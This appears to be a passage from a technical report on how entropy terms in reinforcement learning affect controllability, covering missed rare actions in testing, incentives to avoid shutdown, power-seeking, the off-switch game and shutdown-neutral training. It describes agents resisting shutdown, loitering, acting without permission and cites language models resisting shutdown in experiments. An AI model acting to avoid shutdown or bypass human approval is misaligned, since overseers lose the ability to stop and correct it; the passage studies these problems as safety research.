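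*Randomized Optimal Switching Problem and Related Mirror Descent Flow* (2026) reaches a similar result for problems where the agent switches between operating modes, but leaves open how well the result holds when training relies on samples. Sethi and colleagues also assume exact gradients, so their agent can't miss an action because of unlucky samples.

Annealing recovers the lost return by letting the policy commit later. In the two-action problem, the average loss per choice is Δ/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)), and the average wait before the agent tries the worse action is 1 + e^(Δ/τ) choices. Their product is always Δ, so halving the loss doubles the time the agent needs to detect that the worse action has become the better one. For Δ = 1, the schedule τ = 1/(1 + s) increases the average wait from about 8 choices at s = 1 to about 22,000 at s = 9.

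This is a good bargain if the engineer trusts the reward and expects no further correction.

### Choosing a temperature for one precise step

Suppose a robot can push a part through a narrow slot for a reward of 10 or drop it into a bin for 5. It has 15 movements to choose from. At the start, one takes it to the slot, one takes it to the bin and the other 13 leave it where it is. At the slot, one movement pushes the part through and the other 14 break it and earn nothing. At the bin, any movement drops the part in. The discount factor is 0.99, so going straight to the slot and pushing the part through is worth 9.9.

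The temperature has to satisfy three requirements:

- The robot should make the right movement at the slot at least 99% of the time. This requires 14 e^(−10/τ) ≤ 1/99, or τ ≤ 1.38.
- It should prefer the slot to the bin by at least 99 to 1. With a bonus, this requires 0.99 × 5/τ ≥ log 99. A maximum-entropy return also credits the bin with τ log 15 for its free choice of movement, which reduces the advantage of 5.
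- It should have no incentive to wait forever. Under a maximum-entropy return, endless waiting is worth τ log 13 / 0.01, which has to stay below 9.9.

| Highest temperature that allows | Maximum-entropy return | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at the slot | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| A clear preference for the slot | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| No endless waiting | 0.039 | No limit |

With a maximum-entropy return, a reasonable choice is τ = 0.03. The robot then earns about 9.8, a loss of 0.1, although the standard bound allows a loss of 8.1. But the robot will almost certainly never try the bin, so the entropy term offers no practical protection if the bin later becomes the better option.

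With an entropy bonus, the engineer can choose τ = 1. The robot then tries the bin on about one trip in 140. Its return is about 9.3, mainly because it wastes an average of six steps before setting off. Always taking the most likely movement would raise the return to 9.9. The same change wouldn't help a robot trained with a maximum-entropy return at τ = 1, because its most likely movement is to wait.

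Neither setting keeps the robot experimenting at the slot. Even at τ = 1, it tries any particular wrong movement only about once in 22,000 visits. A higher temperature would make it try wrong movements more often, but it would also break more parts.

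## What entropy costs in controllability

A random policy can be hard to control even when its randomness loses almost no reward. Supervisors can't discover everything it might do through testing, and some entropy terms give it an incentive to avoid shutdown. But randomness also helps supervisors, because the probabilities of a policy's less likely actions can show how much it values them.

### Actions that no test showed

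Suppose a policy takes a harmful action on 0.1% of steps. The chance that it does so at least once in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

so more than a third of 1,000-step tests would miss the action. Over a million steps in use, the policy would take it about 1,000 times.

If an action never appears in N independent test steps, an engineer can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/N. After 10,000 steps without the action, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows about 300 occurrences in a million steps. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment needs only one test from each starting state, although it can still fail in a state that no test reached.

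Designers can make a known dangerous action rarer by penalizing it. Under a soft-optimal policy, an action is a million times less likely than the best one if its value is lower by τ log 10^6, or about 13.8τ. But designers can only penalize actions they have thought of. To guard against others, they can trim the policy before using it, for example by setting every probability below 1% to zero and rescaling the rest. The trimmed policy still chooses randomly among its main actions, but it must be tested separately.

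Randomness in an agent's actions matters most to other people when it changes what happens next. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) measure this unpredictability with the entropy rate, the long-run average entropy of the agent's next state given its current one. They train agents to maximize the usual return minus k times the entropy rate, where k sets the importance of predictability. They also prove that some deterministic policy always achieves the lowest possible entropy rate.

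On a simulated highway, their method with k = 0.5 had an entropy rate of −1.51, compared with −0.88 for PPO. They calculate the rate from the logarithm of squared prediction errors, so this difference means the typical error was about 27% smaller. The agents drove 10% more slowly and stopped overtaking. Their episodes lasted longer, which raised the total reward, but the reward per step was about 8% lower. At a roundabout, agents drove through at a constant high speed because the roundabout was the main source of complexity, so making an agent more predictable does not necessarily make it more cautious.

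This method penalizes the unpredictability of the environment's response to each action, rather than the true entropy rate, so it doesn't directly counteract an entropy term. In a fully deterministic environment, the penalty is zero for every policy, however random its actions. An engineer would still have to lower the temperature or trim the policy.

### An incentive to keep running

Under a maximum-entropy return, shutdown ends the stream of entropy reward, which totals at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), the same quantity that bounds the lost return. For τ = 0.1, ten actions and γ = 0.99, this is about 23. This figure follows from the definition of the return, not from an experiment. A task reward of 0.23 per step would create the same incentive to avoid shutdown, so the entropy reward matters most when the agent has finished its task or receives little reward from it.

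Suppose such an agent can either shut down, which is worth 0, or continue forever without any task reward. Continuing is worth γτ log|A|/(1 − γ), or 22.8. Dividing by the temperature gives the log-odds, so the soft-optimal odds in favour of continuing are

|A|^(γ/(1−γ)) = 10^99 to 1

The temperature cancels out, so lowering it doesn't weaken the preference for continuing when no reward favors either choice. It does let a smaller reward for shutting down outweigh that preference. The reward has to exceed 22.8 at τ = 0.1, but only 0.23 at τ = 0.001.

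The loitering agent in Choe and Kim's grid responded to the same kind of incentive. On its 148-step route at τ = 0.003, it collected 275 nats of entropy, worth 0.83 in reward before discounting. An agent trained with their method took 11 steps and collected 9 nats, worth 0.03. Both agents discounted reward and entropy at the same rate, which suggests that the first one loitered because training had failed to find the best policy. An agent may therefore loiter even when calculations show that loitering is not optimal.

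Choe and Kim also tested a discrete-action version of soft actor-critic on video games. Even at its best point in training, it scored far below PPO in Plunder (1.4 against 4.2) and Leaper (2.6 against 6.5), where an agent can keep acting indefinitely without earning anything. It beat PPO in BigFish, where longer episodes bring more reward. The results show a preference for long episodes, but none of these agents had an off switch, so the experiments did not test whether an agent would resist a person trying to stop it.

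With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, which can reverse the incentive. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent may then end its episodes too early. The default entropy target for a robot with six motors is −6 nats, so at τ = 0.1 the agent loses an average of 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of −60. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the general case, in which an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can because rewards are negative everywhere except at shutdown, where the reward is zero.

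The direction of the incentive can even depend on the units. If the motor commands run from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, the entropy of the same movements increases by log 10, or 2.3 nats, per motor. The total rises from −6 to 7.8 nats, so the agent now gains by continuing.

An ordinary entropy bonus creates neither incentive, because it gives no credit for future entropy, so the agent loses no entropy reward when it is shut down. Engineers who want to include future entropy can subtract its running average, as Yu and colleagues do in SACZero. The agent then gets no entropy reward for a step with average entropy, although it is still drawn to states with above-average entropy. SACZero solved their five-cell chain, but on the harder version of their two-legged walking task, it did worse than a method that leaves out future entropy.

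The incentive to avoid shutdown also depends on how the training code handles interruptions. When an episode reaches a time limit, programmers usually add the estimated value of the steps that would have followed to the return, so the agent loses nothing by running out of time. Treating a shutdown during training the same way removes the incentive to avoid it, whether that incentive comes from entropy or from the task reward.

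### A preference for open options

An agent without an entropy term may also avoid shutdown, because shutdown closes off its options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

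Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V*(s) is the best possible return from s under that function, and E averages over the draws. Power is therefore roughly the reward per step that the agent could get on average with a random goal.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

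A maximum-entropy return rewards open options more directly. With n states to settle in, power is n/(n + 1), which stays below 1, while the entropy of a uniform choice among n actions is log n, which grows without limit. Going from 10 options to 100 raises power only from 0.91 to 0.99 but doubles entropy from 2.3 to 4.6 nats. Under Turner and colleagues' result, shutdown is also still optimal for some reward functions, whereas the entropy reward is added to every reward function.

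Their theorem covers optimal policies, and they leave extending it to trained policies for future work. Krakovna and Kramar later tried this by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects this assumption because trained agents carry what they have learned into new situations. In his example, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. The entropy incentive doesn't depend on this assumption, because the designers put it into the training objective.

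Avoiding shutdown also falls far short of seizing control. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the argument predicts a catastrophe only if agents believe they must disempower humanity to prevent shutdown.

### Reading preferences from action probabilities

A deterministic policy shows which action it prefers but not by how much. A soft-optimal policy with a KL penalty shows both. Its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ), and taking logarithms gives

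τ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the action's advantage. V(s) cancels out when two actions are compared, so with a uniform reference, the difference in their values is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a policy goes left 90% of the time at a two-way junction, the value of going left is higher by 0.22 if τ = 0.1, and by 1.1 if τ = 0.5. An engineer could use this to measure how strongly a policy prefers a proxy, without waiting for it to take the other route.

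With a maximum-entropy return, the values include future entropy as well as reward. In the earlier two-door example, the agent goes right 60% of the time at τ = 0.1, which implies that going right is worth 0.04 more than going left. But going right earns 0.1 less reward. The action probabilities are easier to interpret with an ordinary entropy bonus because the values contain only reward, provided that the code doesn't normalize the advantages, which would change their scale.

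Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, applied the formula to language-model agents. They compared each trained model's token probabilities with those of an earlier or base version, then used the differences to score eight attempts at each task and select the best. On an online shopping test, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 26% of all attempts and 42% of the selected ones. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 49% of tasks. On a tool-use test, the selected attempts succeeded 91.8% of the time, but a single attempt that always took the most likely token did better, at 94.8%.

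The choice of reference model can greatly affect how well the score identifies successful attempts. In a controlled experiment, Oh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban and used the score to select one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference, the selected attempt was successful every time. With a related base model as the reference, the success rate was only 4.1 percentage points higher than with random selection. In a second game, where moves sometimes failed by chance, selection was far from perfect even with the true reference.

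Trained networks satisfy the formula only roughly. Training stops before reaching the optimum, and different states share the same parameters, so a change that corrects one probability can distort another. Many algorithms also limit policy changes with clipping instead of a KL penalty. Oh and colleagues show that sufficiently tight clipping keeps the KL divergence small, but a small divergence doesn't by itself make the log-ratio equal the advantage. They acknowledge that their assumption of near-optimal training is hard to test on public models, whose full training details are usually unknown.

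An engineer who controls the training can test it. Brekelmans and colleagues use a condition called path consistency to check whether a policy is optimal. For every action,

r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − τ log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

must equal V(s). If the result differs between actions, at least some of the implied preferences are wrong. Probabilities of rare actions deserve particular suspicion, because the network has had few chances to learn from them.

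A more serious problem for proxy goals is that training enforces the formula only in the states it reaches. If the cheese in a maze is moved to a place it never occupied in training, the probabilities still show how the policy will act, but they may not correspond to amounts of reward.

### Uncertainty about the goal and the off switch

The best-known argument for why an agent would defer to people depends on the agent's uncertainty about its goal, not on random actions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants. The robot can take an action of unknown utility U, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

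The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its next best choice:

E[ h(U) U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

where h(U) is the probability that the person allows an action with utility U. If the person always decides correctly, this is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, because waiting then prevents the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones.

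*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the robot's belief as a probability p that the action is good. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one −1, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting directly is worth 2p − 1. Waiting is worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

When acting is better than switching off, the robot should defer to the person only if e is less than 1 − p, which means the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

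The last column of the table gives the share of the time that a soft-optimal robot would wait under entropy regularization with τ = 0.1.

| Chance the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Best choice | Share of waiting with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | Wait | 88% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.70 | Wait | 73% |
| 99% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 | Wait | 52% |
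| 99% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.89 | Act | 29% |
| 100% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Act | 27% |

With an entropy term, a robot that has no uncertainty sometimes waits, but only by chance. The term also makes an uncertain robot sometimes bypass the person. In the second row, a robot that should always wait acts without permission 27% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend the result to a person whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

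σ² E[h′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here h′ is the slope of h and measures how closely the person's decisions track utility. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person decides almost at random, the robot has little reason to wait, even when it is very uncertain.

One objection is that this uncertainty may disappear. As σ approaches zero, so does the robot's incentive to defer to a person who decides correctly, and its incentive to defer to an error-prone person can become negative. Suppose the robot starts with a uniform prior over the share of its actions that are good, then sees 49 good results in a row. The chance that its next action is bad is now 1/51, or just under 2%. If the person makes mistakes 2% of the time, the robot no longer has a reason to wait. A robot that has learned a proxy could become just as confident if all 49 results came from situations where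 the proxy works.

Making the robot permanently unsure can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that a robot that can learn about the person's preferences in other ways might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

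A different approach is to make the value of obeying a shutdown command independent of how confident the robot is about its task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the command as an emergency stop, whose utility doesn't depend on what the robot is doing.

### Choosing at random when to stop

Thornley and colleagues have proposed using randomness for shutdown itself. Their aim is an agent that has no preference between shorter and longer runs, and so has nothing to gain by resisting shutdown. As Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a reward that discourages them from repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. They score each policy on

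Neutrality = − Σ_l Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

where L is the length of the run. This is the entropy of the run length, measured in bits, and it can differ greatly from the entropy of the agent's actions. Choe and Kim's loitering agent chose its actions very randomly but consistently produced long runs.

In small grids, agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the run. The trained agents were nearly neutral between shorter and longer runs, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose.

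Thorstad objects that this standard misses a loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the run and gets ten. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with others of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the longer run offers more coins.

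He also questions whether the loss is necessary, because an agent that cares about people's preferences can treat a request to stop as evidence that continuing would be harmful. He cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 language models resisted shutdown 88–95% of the time while solving mathematics problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.
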